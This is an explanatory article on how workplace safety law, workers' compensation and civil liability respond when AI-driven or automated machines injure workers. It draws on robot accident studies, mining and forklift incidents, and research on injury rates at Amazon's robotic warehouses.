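# Workplace safety law when an AI system causes an injury

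## How an AI system can injure a worker, and which laws respond

Workplace safety law requires employers, and in some countries the makers and suppliers of equipment, to prevent injury and illness at work. In the United States it rests on the *Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970*, which aims to secure safe and healthful conditions "so far as possible" for every working person. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) writes and enforces the detailed rules. Britain's counterpart is the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), and the European Union and Australia have their own laws. Lawmakers wrote most workplace safety law to address hazards created by machines and human supervisors, such as an unguarded press or a foreman who sends someone up a bad ladder.

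Software now makes some of the decisions that supervisors and machine operators used to make. An AI system is software whose behaviour comes at least partly from training on data. A traditional factory robot is automated but is not AI, because it repeats steps that an engineer wrote out in advance. The difference is not visible from the outside. Sadowski (2025), in *You vs. the Robot Factory*, notes that a self-driving forklift may run on trained software or on fixed rules. An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, through machines, other software or instructions to people.

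### From a decision to an injury

Software has no physical substance, so it cannot crush a foot or burn a lung the way a forklift or a chemical can. Sadowski, whose work the US research institute for occupational safety (NIOSH) funded, builds an account of AI hazards on this observation. Trained software changes the risk from existing hazards by affecting how often a collision happens, in what circumstances, and which precautions still work against it. Sadowski makes an exception for stress, because software that watches people or reorganises their jobs can harm their health directly.

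In all other cases, the system's decision reaches the worker's body indirectly, by three main routes. The most obvious is that the software moves a machine. *Algorithms and the future of work* (2022), by Howard, then the director of NIOSH, describes the risk of collisions with robots that work alongside people. These can happen because the robot or the person does something unexpected, or because the sensors that protect people nearby degrade. The paper also cites Boeing's 737 Max, on which a faulty sensor fed wrong readings to flight software, which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. That software followed fixed rules, so the example shows that a bad input can make a program move a heavy machine dangerously even if the program was not trained on data.

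An AI system can also injure someone by telling them what to do, or how fast to do it. Software that assigns, paces, monitors or evaluates work is usually called algorithmic management. Sadowski imagines a factory where this software is a chatbot on each worker's phone. One wrong instruction could send a worker to repair machinery that is still live. Howard lists software that allocates shifts, plans delivery routes, directs warehouse workers' movements and scores their performance continuously, and warns that the work can demand more than a person's body or attention can manage. Injuries caused by the pace of work develop more slowly and may have no specific date, and a back injury that follows months of quotas is harder to trace to a decision than a collision is.

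The last way an AI system can injure a worker is by failing to warn of a danger. People stop checking for a danger once a system is supposed to do it for them. Sadowski's example is a ventilation system that uses chemical sensors, and cameras that detect whether anyone is in the room. The system might malfunction in humid Florida if its developer trained it in dry California. The cameras might fail to recognise some workers because the training images included too few people like them, or the sensors might clog. The chemical was already in the building, but workers who trust the system too much will not step in when it goes wrong. Too little trust is also dangerous, because a worker may override odd behaviour that is in fact keeping the air clean. Sadowski wonders whether a laser curtain, or a door with a switch, might be safer than a camera and a trained model when the only task is to detect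 that someone has entered a restricted area.

These routes overlap. Someone who works near a self-driving vehicle is exposed to a moving machine and also relies on it to detect them.

### The forklift example

The following accident is invented, and it has no fixed location, because the rules differ between countries while the facts can stay the same.

A warehouse runs self-driving forklifts among its pickers, the workers who collect goods for orders. The forklifts use one vendor's vision model, which recognises people and obstacles in camera images, and another vendor's routing software, which plans where each forklift goes. A forklift hits a picker who is kneeling to clear a jam, and the picker is hospitalised with a broken leg.

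The first vendor had updated the vision model two weeks before the accident. A manager had switched off a slow-down zone, where the forklifts automatically reduce speed, after a run of false stops. Workers had also logged near misses, in which a forklift came close to hitting someone.

The known facts don't show what went wrong inside the forklift. The vision model may have failed to recognise a kneeling person, or it may have recognised the picker correctly and the routing software may have handled that information badly. The brakes may also have been worn. The hazard itself is old, since a forklift with a human driver could have hit the same picker in the same place. A newer risk is that a company with nobody on site can change how the forklift behaves without changing how it looks.

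### Safety law, compensation and lawsuits

The broken leg can set off three legal processes, which people often confuse. Under workplace safety law, a government inspector checks whether the employer met its duties, and the usual results are a fine and an order to fix the problem. The fine goes to the government, not to the picker.

The picker's hospital bill falls under workers' compensation, an insurance scheme that pays for work injuries without anyone having to prove fault. It covers medical care and rehabilitation, replaces some of the lost wages, and supports the families of workers who die. American states began setting up these schemes in 1911, nearly sixty years before Congress passed the federal safety statute. According to Murphy and Welch's *Workers' Compensation* (2026), the schemes covered nearly 150 million jobs in 2023 and paid out $64.1 billion, a little under half of it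 for medical care. Employers paid 98 cents for every $100 of covered wages.

Those payments are part of a bargain in which workers get prompt care and income, and employers are largely spared lawsuits from their own staff. Texas is an exception, according to NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, because employers there may opt out of buying the coverage but can then be sued. The bargain also leaves gaps for workers. Murphy and Welch's totals exclude wages that workers lose during unpaid waiting periods, and their count of covered jobs does not include gig work. Howard describes algorithmic management as especially pervasive in the gig economy, so some of the people whom software manages most closely are missing from those figures.

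The third process is a civil suit, in which the injured person seeks damages from whoever was responsible. The picker might allege negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care, or a defective product. Because workers' compensation usually shields the employer, the likely defendants are the two software vendors, the forklift's manufacturer, and the integrator, which built the vehicles and their controls into a working installation. Howard thought the compensation question was clear for a worker hurt by a robot running on algorithms. In 2022, it was unsettled whether that worker could sue on the ground that the algorithm itself was a defective product.

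US law deliberately keeps these processes separate. The safety statute's section *Applicability of This Act* leaves workers' compensation law unchanged, along with employers' and employees' liabilities for work injuries under other laws. Under OSHA's *Recording and Reporting Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* (2001), an employer who records an injury does not admit fault or a broken rule by doing so, and the record does not establish that the worker qualifies for benefits. The warehouse could therefore log the broken leg, and its insurer could pay for it, before anyone had decided whether the slow-down zone should have stayed on.

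### But-for, proximate and root causes

A lawyer and a safety engineer may give different answers about what caused an accident and both be correct, because they mean different things by "cause."

A but-for cause is something without which the injury would not have happened. *Causation in the Law*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes this as by far the dominant test of factual cause in both civil and criminal cases. If a forklift moving at the reduced speed would have stopped in time, the manager's decision to switch off the zone was a but-for cause. The update to the vision model was not a but-for cause if the previous version would also have missed a kneeling figure, even if the update's timing looks suspicious.

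The but-for test counts far too many events as causes. The accident would not have happened without the jam, or without the customer's order that brought the picker to that spot. The test can also exclude real causes. If two faults were each enough to cause the collision, removing just one would not have prevented it, so neither counts as a cause. Courts generally reject that result where two culpable people each did enough to cause the harm.

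Lawyers narrow down the causes of an injury by looking for a proximate cause, one close enough to the harm, and foreseeable enough, for the law to attach liability to it. In a 2014 decision quoted by the Federalist Society, the US Supreme Court explained that a great many things contribute to any event, but the law counts only those with a sufficient connection to the result as proximate causes. This test rules out the customer's order, but the manager's decision and the vendor's update are serious candidates. No precise definition settles the cases in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the usual formulas (the cause must not be remote, the route to the harm must not be freakish, the harm must have been foreseeable) and notes that judges treat them as synonyms even though their own decisions show that they are not. *Proximate Cause Explained* (Knobe and Shapiro, 2021) describes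 an old dispute between those who think proximate cause is a fact about the world and those who think judges are deciding who ought to answer for the harm and calling the result causation.

A root cause is an underlying condition in design, management or organisation that made the injury possible and that someone can correct. OSHA's *The Importance of Root Cause Analysis During Incident Investigation*, a 2016 fact sheet written with the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives the example of a worker who slips on a puddle of oil. In a shallow investigation, the oil is mopped up and the worker is told to be careful. In a better one, investigators also ask where the oil came from and why nobody had cleaned it up, and may find that the plant had no working system for inspecting and repairing its equipment. There is often more than one root cause. British inspectors work in a similar way. HSE's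 *Investigation* guidance gives the example of a vehicle hitting a pipe. The impact is the immediate cause, but the underlying causes might include poor driver training, badly scheduled maintenance, or a designer's decision to put the pipe in the wrong place.

The vision model's failure to detect the picker is only the immediate cause of the injury. Finding the root causes means asking about the organisation, including whether anyone tested the update on people who were kneeling or bending before it went live, whether one manager could switch off a safety feature without a second person reviewing the decision, and who read the near-miss log. OSHA's fact sheet describes a chemical plant where flammable material had leaked several times without catching fire, and the employer blamed operator error each time. Then a leak ignited and killed several workers. A proper analysis would have traced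 the problem to funding cuts and faulty instruments, which the operators could not control. A warehouse that blames each near miss on a careless pedestrian could make the same mistake.

### Breach without injury, injury without breach

An employer usually breaks safety law by exposing people to a risk, even if no one is injured, so a safety inspector can often establish a violation without proving that it caused an injury.

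In *Bethlehem Steel Corporation v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1979), the Third Circuit, a US federal appeals court, upheld a safety charge without requiring proof that the hazard was the proximate cause of a worker's death. In January 1978, during a snowstorm with high winds, a crew at a ship repair yard in Hoboken, New Jersey, was using a crane to pull a 300-foot electric cable out of a ship. One of the men, Richard Brown, fell to a lower deck and died the same day. The government argued that the end of the cable had swung loose and knocked him over the rail, and the company replied that the accident could not have happened that way. The judges considered much of this argument irrelevant. Running a crane in a near-blizzard was a recognised danger in the industry, which was enough to breach the general duty clause, the US rule that employers must keep work free of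 recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious harm. A second charge, that the crew should have steadied the load with ropes, best fitted the government's account of how Brown died, but the court rejected it because experienced witnesses testified that such a cable was unlikely to swing.

In England and Wales, health and safety offences also need no proof of actual harm, because the offence lies in creating the risk, according to the Sentencing Council, whose guidelines judges there must normally follow. The fine can rise, however, if the breach was a significant cause of an injury, meaning that it contributed more than trivially. An employer's failure to make changes after earlier incidents also counts towards high culpability, so the warehouse's near-miss log could be used as evidence against its owner.

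An injury does not always prove a violation. In *Marshall v. L E Myers Company* (1978), another US appeals court accepted that a death showed the potential for injury, but held that the government had not proved that the employer failed to free the site of a recognised hazard. Quoting an earlier ruling, the judges wrote that hazardous conduct is not by itself sufficient evidence of a violation, "even when the ...". In *Regina v Porter* (2008), the English Court of Appeal quashed a conviction that followed a child's injury from jumping off a flight of steps in a school playground. The steps were well built and the playground had no record of similar accidents. The Estates Gazette reported that the court quashed the conviction because prosecutors had to prove a real risk, not a fanciful or hypothetical one.

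The warehouse may therefore have been in breach before the picker knelt down, perhaps from the moment the manager switched off the zone. An inspector could have found the same violation even if the forklift had stopped before hitting the picker. If there had been no near misses or false stops, and the vendor had tested the update thoroughly but it failed in a way nobody could have foreseen, the employer might owe no fine for the same broken leg. Workers' compensation would still pay the hospital.

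## What the record of robot accidents shows

What an employer should have foreseen depends partly on what has already happened to other people. The US record of robot accidents goes back to a death at a Ford plant in 1979. Almost all of these accidents involved automated machines rather than AI, and typically the robot did what its program specified while someone was in its way.

### Three ways of counting

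The United States has no register of robot injuries, so researchers have to search records that agencies keep for other purposes. Three studies have done this, each using a different set of records.

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) identified 41 deaths over 26 years in a national census of fatal work injuries. The Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles the census from death certificates, inspectors' reports, news stories and other documents, and includes a few lines on how each person died. Layne, a NIOSH researcher, searched those lines for "robot" and related terms such as "driverless" and "laser guided", then read each match to check that a robot had played a part. Stationary robots accounted for 34 of the 41 deaths (83%). In 32 of the 41 deaths (78%), the robot struck the worker while moving under its own power.

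Twenty-four of the 41 descriptions mention maintenance, but only 17 specify the job. In 12 of those, the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. These tasks interrupt production briefly, and a machine operator might do them routinely.

Deaths are a small part of the harm. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) found 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022 in OSHA's severe injury reports. Stationary robots caused 54 of the accidents and 66 injuries, mainly amputated fingers and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused 23 accidents and 27 injuries, mainly broken legs and feet, like the picker's broken leg in the forklift example. They called for collision-avoidance systems that can detect a single hand or foot, and for more detailed reports.

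*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) uses insurance records, so it includes much less serious injuries. A keyword search found 2,399 possible claims. Three reviewers read each one and identified 1,076 that involved a robot. In 85% of these, the worker needed only medical treatment or missed no more than a week of work, and the median claim cost $532. Six workers who could never return to any job accounted for about half of the $8.3 million total. The study defines robot-related claims broadly. About a fifth were for overexertion, which includes straining a back while loading parts for a robot, and a tenth were for slips, trips and falls.

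| Study | Records searched | Years | Cases | Stationary robots | Mobile robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | National census of work deaths | 1992–2017 | 41 deaths | 34 | 7 |
| Sanders and colleagues | Severe injury reports to OSHA | 2015–2022 | 77 accidents | 54 | 23 |
| Suresh and colleagues | Ohio compensation claims | 2001–2020 | 1,076 claims | 937 | 64 (75 undetermined) |

Mobile robots were involved in 30% of the severe accidents but only 17% of the deaths. They may tend to break bones rather than kill, or the severe injury reports may be more recent, from a time when more of these machines were in use. These figures aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

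Only 34 of the Ohio claims, or 3.2%, involved what the study classes as autonomous or automatic robots. This category includes automated guided vehicles, which may contain no trained software, so the figure is not the share of injuries that AI caused. One of these vehicles rolled over the hand of a worker who was reaching underneath it for a safety switch. The reviewers could not classify another 21% of the claims. In 54.8% they could not tell whether the robot was in a cage, and in 32.7% they could not tell whether its power was on. The missing information about power is a serious gap, because so many of the deaths happened to people who were working on a machine that still had power.

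### Why the numbers are hard to read

None of the three studies can show how dangerous robots are, because none has a count of the people who work near them. The deaths Layne counted stayed at seven to nine in each period of five or six years, while annual installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. This is weak evidence that the risk per robot fell, because the installation figures are global and the deaths are American, and because a robot that nobody approaches adds little danger. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) cites one of the few actual rates, one accident for every 40 robots in Sweden in 1977, but that rate is per robot, not per worker.

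Robot-related claims in Ohio fell by 51% between 2001 and 2020, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that newer safety standards for robots may have helped. But they could not calculate claim rates because they did not have a reliable employee count for every employer. Fewer factory jobs or a growing reluctance to file would also reduce the number of claims.

The Ohio data also leave out most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves. This probably explains why the Ohio claims include only one payment of death benefits, while Layne found six robot deaths in the state. The two studies cover different years, but the deaths in Layne's study clustered at larger employers, and 12 of the 41 were in factories making vehicles and other transport equipment.

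Even the number of deaths is uncertain. NIOSH (2017) announced that its researchers had identified 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015. Layne, at the same institute, covered two more years and found only 41. NIOSH's *Robotics in the Workplace* now gives the lower figure, and Layne's paper does not explain the change. A stricter reading of the accident descriptions might account for it, since Layne excluded cases in which a robot was part of the victim's job but not of the accident. Layne still thinks 41 is too low, because the search terms did not include "manipulator", "effector" or "AMR", the usual abbreviation for an autonomous mobile robot.

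A keyword search can also return irrelevant cases. The first page of results for "robot" in OSHA's *Accident Search Results* lists five deaths from September 2022 to February 2024. In the most recent, a robot arm crushed an employee, but another death was from natural causes.

Short descriptions limit what a researcher can learn from a case. Maintenance appears in 42% of the descriptions Layne studied from 1992 to 2004 and in 73% of those from 2005 to 2017. Maintenance may have become a more common setting for these deaths, but census staff also had much more space for descriptions starting in 2011. Layne therefore treats the maintenance figures as minimums.

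### The unexpected restart

Those maintenance deaths fit a sequence that safety investigators have described for decades. A part jams or dirt covers a sensor, and the robot stops because its program is waiting for a signal, such as confirmation that a part is in position. A worker goes in to fix the problem. The robot looks off, but its motors or hydraulics are still energized and its program is only paused. When the worker pulls out the jammed part or wipes the sensor, the missing signal arrives and the robot makes its next movement while the worker is still within reach, often with something solid behind them, such as a press or a post.

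A worker who has done this many times without harm has little reason to expect a different result. The standard protection is lockout/tagout, in which someone cuts off the machine's energy supply and locks it off before anyone services the machine. This works whatever the program is waiting for, because a signal can't move a machine that has no energy. Layne names lockout/tagout and proper guarding of the robot's cell as the most effective ways to prevent accidents with traditional industrial robots.

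A death in Washington State in 2015 followed this sequence. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, by Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, summarises the state's investigation, part of a NIOSH-backed programme that studies workplace deaths to prevent more of them. A water bottling company used laser-guided driverless forklifts in its warehouse. When sensors detected something in a forklift's path, the forklift stopped and sounded an alarm until the obstruction was gone, then started moving again by itself. The manufacturer's instructions required workers to press the emergency stop before removing an obstruction.

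A 45-year-old dock coordinator heard the alarm and went to the vehicle. Investigators believe a piece of plastic had torn off a pallet and caught on the forks, and that he tried to remove it without pressing the emergency stop. He was probably bending or kneeling under the raised forks, where the sensor did not reach. Once the plastic was out of the way, the forklift resumed work, and the forks came down and crushed him against the vehicle.

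The investigators recommended that employers put the manufacturer's requirements into their own written procedures, train workers in them, and check that people follow them. These measures all depend on a worker remembering a rule when a stopped machine looks harmless. A forklift that stayed still until someone outside its reach pressed a button would probably have protected this worker even if he had forgotten the rule.

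This accident closely resembles the forklift example, since in both a worker was low down, clearing something near a driverless vehicle. An investigator would therefore need to find out whether the forklift that hit the picker had been travelling or standing still. If it had stopped because of the jam and started again once the picker cleared the blockage, the restart logic may matter more than the vision model, and the vendor's update might have nothing to do with the injury.

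### A robot that never stopped

A worker can also enter a robot's working area while the robot is running normally. In July 1984 a 34-year-old operator at a die-casting company went into the area of a robot that moved castings from one machine to the next. Sanderson and colleagues, who investigated for NIOSH, could not establish why. He had an air hose, and co-workers thought he wanted to blow scrap metal off the floor. The robot repeated a cycle of 27 steps about once a minute, and during one of them its rear end pinned him against a steel post.

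The operator of the next machine could not see where the accident happened and went to look only after hearing the air hose hiss for 10 to 15 minutes. The robot had stalled but was still pressing on the man's chest. Co-workers tried and failed to move it with its teach pendant, the handheld control for programming a robot. The director of manufacturing freed him with a pendant from another robot, but the man died five days later.

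Sanderson and colleagues wrote that the major factor "may have been his own behavior". He had fifteen years' experience in die casting, had finished a week's training on the robot three weeks earlier, and had ignored co-workers' warnings about going in while it was running. Their description of the site suggests that his behavior was only part of the cause. The company had put up a safety rail with a gate that was supposed to stop the robot when it opened, but the rail had a 32-inch gap at one end and a 19-inch gap at the other. The post was a safety device meant to stop the arm if it swung out of control, but it created the place where he died.

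Neither the operator nor the managers had recognised that danger. NIOSH's *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984), the institute's warning that December, suggests that he thought he was safe because he was outside the arm's working area. The rear of the robot swung through a separate space. After his death the company replaced the rails with a fence that covered the gaps.

Sanderson and colleagues compared the case with four deaths in Japan and found the same pattern: experienced workers went in to fix a problem, and the robot pushed them against other equipment. Two of the Japanese deaths did involve someone starting the robot. One man switched a robot back on before he was clear of it, and another died when a colleague started a welding robot without knowing he was there. These cases also show that a robot can be restarted without a sensor triggering it.

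Non-fatal accidents were less often linked to repairs than fatal ones. Of 36 robot injuries in a Swedish series that Sanderson and colleagues cite, 15 happened during repair, programming or setting up, and 14 during normal operation.

A few lines of text are not enough to tell how many of Layne's 24 maintenance deaths involved a restart and how many involved a robot that had never stopped. In the accidents that investigators have described in detail, the robot was still energized. Layne describes four investigations by NIOSH and its state partners, including those of the 1984 and 2015 deaths, and in all four the worker was in contact with a robot that nobody had properly shut down. In 2016 a robot in Alabama restarted and killed Regina Elsea while she and three co-workers were clearing a sensor fault, according to the US Department of Labor (2023).

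### When the machine has the wrong information

Some accidents resulted from problems with a machine's sensor or map data about its surroundings. These cases matter more for AI systems, which are often used in vehicles and robots mainly to interpret the surroundings.

The best-known robot accident is weaker evidence of AI causing an injury than its headlines suggested. In November 2023 a robot at a vegetable packing plant in Goseong, South Korea, gripped a man and pressed him against a conveyor belt. He worked for the company that installed the robot and was checking whether it was working properly. Police at first believed that the robot's sensor had registered him as a box, according to Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box*. But in CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023), the head of investigations at the local police station described a simple machine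 without AI that moved boxes onto pallets. Another police official said that security footage showed the man approaching with a box in his hands, which had probably triggered the robot, and that it was "clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box".

On that account, the sensor detected a box, as it was meant to, but nothing in the machine checked whether a person was holding it. Kim reported for the Associated Press, in *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*, that early evidence pointed to human error more than to a fault in the machine. Police were still investigating possible defects at the time, and the press reports contain no final finding.

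A technician testing whether a sensor triggers a robot needs the robot to have power, so lockout/tagout is not available for that part of the job. "Human error" would therefore be an incomplete explanation of an injury during such a test, as it was in 1984. NIOSH's warning that year already covered this kind of work, and advised running robots at reduced speed during programming and maintenance, with a second person present who could switch the robot off.

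Mines in Western Australia have used driverless haul trucks for more than a decade. *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), published by the state's safety regulator, WorkSafe Western Australia, describes a restart accident involving these trucks. A trailer that provided wireless coverage failed, and two driverless trucks stopped. Two operators went out to drive them back manually. Everyone assumed that the trucks had lost their connection and could not move on their own.

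In fact the trucks still had a connection. They had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost theirs, and the system keeps driverless trucks away from any vehicle it can no longer track. As the operators were about to climb aboard, someone deactivated the last of those vehicles, which removed the protected zone around it. The trucks resumed their last command, sounded their horns twice and drove forward. One operator got into the cab and took control, and the other moved out of the way.

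Nobody had touched the trucks, so the operators had no reason to connect a change in another vehicle with the truck in front of them. The report lists several contributory causes, including that neither operator had looked at the lights showing each truck's status, that earlier communication faults may have dulled people's sense of danger, and that the trucks did not detect a person about to board. WorkSafe Western Australia recommended that mines define the states in which people may approach a truck and make those states recognisable in the field.

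In another accident, described in WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, a control room operator on a night shift sent a driverless truck through a right turn and around a loop to position it under an excavator. The turn existed in the control system, but nobody had marked the intersection on the ground. The driver of an oncoming water cart saw too late that the truck was going to turn and could not avoid a collision. The truck detected the cart but was travelling at about 40 kilometres an hour and could not stop in time. The cart driver had minor injuries.

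The water cart had a screen that showed the truck's intended path, but the driver was not fully aware of where the truck was going. The regulator put this down partly to poor procedures for changing roads in the control system. A warehouse has a similar weakness if it lets a vendor change its forklifts' software without telling the pickers, because their knowledge of the machines is then out of date.

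Weather can also leave the software with poor information about ground conditions. AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident* reports that an unloaded driverless truck at BHP's Jimblebar mine lost traction during a storm and slid into the path of a loaded one.

### Trained models in the record

No investigator named a trained model as a cause in any of these accidents. The Korean police said the robot had no AI, and the regulator didn't mention trained software in either of its mining reports. Layne thought most of the 41 deaths involved traditional industrial robots.

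Cases from 2025 look much like those from the 1980s. In January 2025 a robotic arm at a food packaging manufacturer in Queensland restarted, knocked a worker over and pressed down on them, breaking three ribs. The employer had no procedure for isolating the machine and no safeguard to make the arm safe before people went in. It pleaded guilty, and in July 2026 a magistrate fined it 125,000 Australian dollars, according to the state's work health and safety prosecutor, OWHSP (2026). In June 2025 a temporary worker on a welding line in Japan leaned in between a transfer robot and a welding fixture to check the equipment. The robot trapped the worker, who died in January 2026, according to the Shizuoka Labour Bureau's list of workplace deaths, *死亡災害発生状況(1月把握分)* (2026). Neither account mentions trained software.

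This is only weak evidence that AI systems rarely injure workers. The three American studies end in 2017, 2020 and 2022, so they miss the machines that employers have bought since. Injury records also have no standard place to note what kind of software a machine was running, and the Ohio claims describe each accident in one to three sentences. If the picker's employer filed a claim saying that a forklift had broken an employee's leg, the accident would go into the statistics as an ordinary collision. The Ohio researchers would have missed it because their search terms included "driverless" and "automated guide" but not "forklift".

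Accident records show even less about software that directs people. A warehouse picker who injured their back after months of working to a quota set by such software would appear in none of the three studies, unless someone happened to mention a robot when describing the injury.

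## Warehouse automation and injuries caused by the pace of work

The studies of robot accidents leave out injuries such as a back strained by months of working to meet quotas, but other records include them. US warehouse employers have to report injuries to OSHA for each site, and OSHA publishes the figures. Researchers, a Senate committee and Amazon have all used these figures, mostly to argue about Amazon, whose US warehouses employ more than 740,000 people.

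### How software sets the pace

In a warehouse without robots, pickers spend much of the shift walking. They pull a cart between the shelves, learn where things are and choose their own route. *Unfulfilled* (Kowalski, 2025) describes warehouses where low, flat robots carry the shelves instead. The picker stands at a station with a few feet of room while robots bring one shelf after another. The picker starts and stops the machine but has to wait for it before beginning the next task, and the system reports their productivity as they work. An employee who developed the training told Kowalski that a new picker could work with the robots after an hour of instruction, while the older methods took several weeks to learn.

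The walking was tiring, but it also broke up the reaching and lifting. Without it, a picker can handle far more items an hour by repeating the same few movements. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) summarises what Amazon workers wrote about this online. People at robotic sites called the job "not physically exhausting", but some reported pick rates two to three times those at other sites. The Verge Today reports that quotas rose from about 100 items an hour to as many as 400.

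Software also checks whether each person keeps up. The most detailed account of how Amazon does this is *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate's health and labour committee (HELP). Workers told the staff that they had to pick up to 450 items an hour or stow up to 350. On a machine that seals small envelopes, the target was 600 an hour, or one every six seconds. Over a ten-hour shift with an hour's break, that is 5,400 envelopes.

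Amazon also measures the seconds between one scan and the next. On a warehouse tour, committee staff saw timers that reset with every scan. One worker had to average 13 seconds or less between scans over a whole shift, and time spent stretching, going to the bathroom or waiting for a broken machine counted against the average. Another measure totals each worker's inactive time. The committee found that automated systems start disciplinary proceedings against workers who fall behind, and that these can end in dismissal.

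Little of this requires AI in the sense of trained software, since an ordinary program can count scans and reset a timer. The studies below don't separate trained systems from ones that follow fixed rules, so they are evidence about software that sets and enforces a pace, whether or not it is trained.

### An injury without a date

In December 2018 a can of bear repellent burst in Amazon's warehouse in Robbinsville, New Jersey, and the fumes sent 24 workers to hospital. Local officials said at the time that an automated machine had punctured the can. It is less certain whether the machine malfunctioned. An unattributed post on the blog Failure First says it did not, but this is weak evidence. A robot could easily pierce a can while working as programmed, as the robots were in most of the accidents in the previous section. In that case the root cause would be how the warehouse stored a pressurised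 irritant among moving machines.

Investigators of the Robbinsville incident could start from a day, a place and an object. A strain injury has none of these. OnLabor's *Amazon's approach to robotics is seriously injuring warehouse workers* describes a worker named Dixon, whose back failed after nearly 100,000 lifts in two months at a robotic warehouse. No single lift passes the but-for test, because Dixon's back would probably have failed without it. The rate might pass, because a lower rate would have meant fewer lifts. But an employer can always ask whether the cause was an old injury, a second job or a weekend of moving furniture, and the answer is rarely clear.

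Many of these injuries may never be recorded. Day (2023), in *Half of Amazon's warehouse workers are injured after just 3 years*, reported on a survey in which more than two-thirds of Amazon's US warehouse workers said they had taken unpaid time off to recover from pain or exhaustion. People in pain may have been more willing to answer. Still, an employer's injury log will not show time off that a worker takes without reporting an injury.

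The pace of work can also contribute to accidents that happen on a specific date. Workers told the Senate staff that they skipped ladders, or lifted heavy items without asking for help, because the safe way took too long. In the forklift example, time spent clearing a jam might count against the picker, who would then have a reason to kneel in the aisle immediately instead of waiting for a colleague to stop the vehicles. An investigator looking for root causes would want the picker's target and idle-time record for that shift, which a report on the forklift's sensors would not contain.

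### Fewer severe injuries, more lesser ones

The best evidence on how robots affect warehouse injuries comes from *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025), which compared Amazon fulfilment centres with and without robots. Robots were associated with 40% fewer severe injuries, meaning those that caused workers to miss days of work, and 77% more non-severe ones. An earlier version of the paper, with the same main estimates, used annual injury records from 141 centres between 2016 and 2020.

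The first result makes sense if robots take over heavy hauling and long walks, which expose people to falls and broken bones. To test whether pace explained the second, the researchers looked at busy periods such as Prime Day and Black Friday. In those periods, sprains and strains rose at robotic sites compared with cuts, fractures and bruises, and compared with the other sites. The test is good because the building and the robots stay the same while the workload jumps. It doesn't fully isolate pace, since warehouses also hire temporary staff for the rush, and new staff may get hurt more often.

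The two percentages apply to different numbers of injuries, so subtracting one from the other does not give the net effect. If the estimates are right, robots increase total injuries wherever an ordinary site has more than about half as many non-severe injuries as severe ones (0.40 divided by 0.77 is 0.52).

Other comparisons of Amazon's sites seem to contradict this one. Engadget reported that an analysis by the investigative newsroom Reveal found a 50% higher rate of serious injury at Amazon's robotic sites. Amazon said on its website that its robotic sites had lower rates of both recordable injuries and injuries that caused lost work time in 2022.

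| Comparison | Years | Injuries counted | Robotic sites against others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burtch and colleagues | 2016–2020 | Missed work | 40% fewer |
| Burtch and colleagues | 2016–2020 | No missed work | 77% more |
| Reveal, reported by Engadget | 2016–2019 | Missed work or restricted duties | 50% higher rate |
| Amazon | 2022 | All recordable injuries; lost-time injuries | Both rates lower |

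The findings differ partly because the sources define serious injuries differently. Reveal's "serious" injuries include those that put a worker on restricted duties, which Burtch and colleagues counted as non-severe. The large rise in non-severe injuries could therefore push Reveal's figure up even while fewer people missed work. Amazon's figures are for a later year, after it had opened more sites and changed some of its equipment.

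Simple comparisons between sites also mix the effect of robots with other differences, most obviously in the goods they handle. Amazon uses robots mainly in centres for small items, while televisions and furniture go through sites without them, so a lower injury rate at a robotic site may partly reflect lighter boxes. Robotic sites also tend to be large, and large warehouses report more injuries per worker than small ones. Amazon chose which sites to automate, and may have chosen those where it already expected the most work.

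Whether an injury counts as severe depends partly on the employer. A sprained wrist is recorded as non-severe if the company finds the worker light duties, but as severe if it has none to offer and sends the worker home. Some of the shift that Burtch and colleagues measured could therefore come from differences in how sites handle injured workers.

Kowalski's study avoids several of these problems, though it measured working conditions, not injuries. In 2022 and 2023 it surveyed 1,506 hourly workers at 16 centres run by another American retailer, which handles the same products everywhere but uses robots at some sites and conveyor belts or hand-pulled carts at others. Workers at robotic sites reported less control over their tasks and lower satisfaction than those at cart sites, but about the same as those at conveyor sites. Robot users at fixed stations reported higher physical demands than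 those who moved around the building with mobile robots. This suggests that confinement to one spot causes some of the harm, and that a warehouse can use robots without confining workers this way.

### Amazon's injury rate and its internal studies

The Senate committee compared injury rates at Amazon's warehouses with those at other companies' warehouses. In 2023 Amazon recorded 6.54 injuries per 100 full-time workers, while the average for all warehouses was 4.8. The committee found that Amazon's rate was nearly twice that of non-Amazon warehouses in every year from 2017 to 2023.

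Amazon prefers to compare itself with warehouses that have at least 1,000 employees, whose average injury rate was 5.4. The committee objected that only 168 of Amazon's 419 warehouses are that large. Amazon also owns about two-thirds of the country's 255 warehouses of that size, so the benchmark consists mostly of its own sites. The objection is strong, but the committee's own comparison is also flawed, because it compares a company that has many very large sites with an industry of mostly smaller ones. Small employers may also record a smaller share of their injuries. A fairer test would compare Amazon's large sites with the 87 that other companies run.

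Amazon and the Senate committee also measure from different starting years. Amazon's injury rate fell by more than a quarter between 2019 and 2023, and the company cites this drop when disputing the committee's conclusions, as in Transport Topics' *Amazon Rejects Senate Report on Workplace Safety Standards*. But the 2019 rate was unusually high, 24% above the 2017 rate. Between 2017 and 2023, the rate fell by only about 10%.

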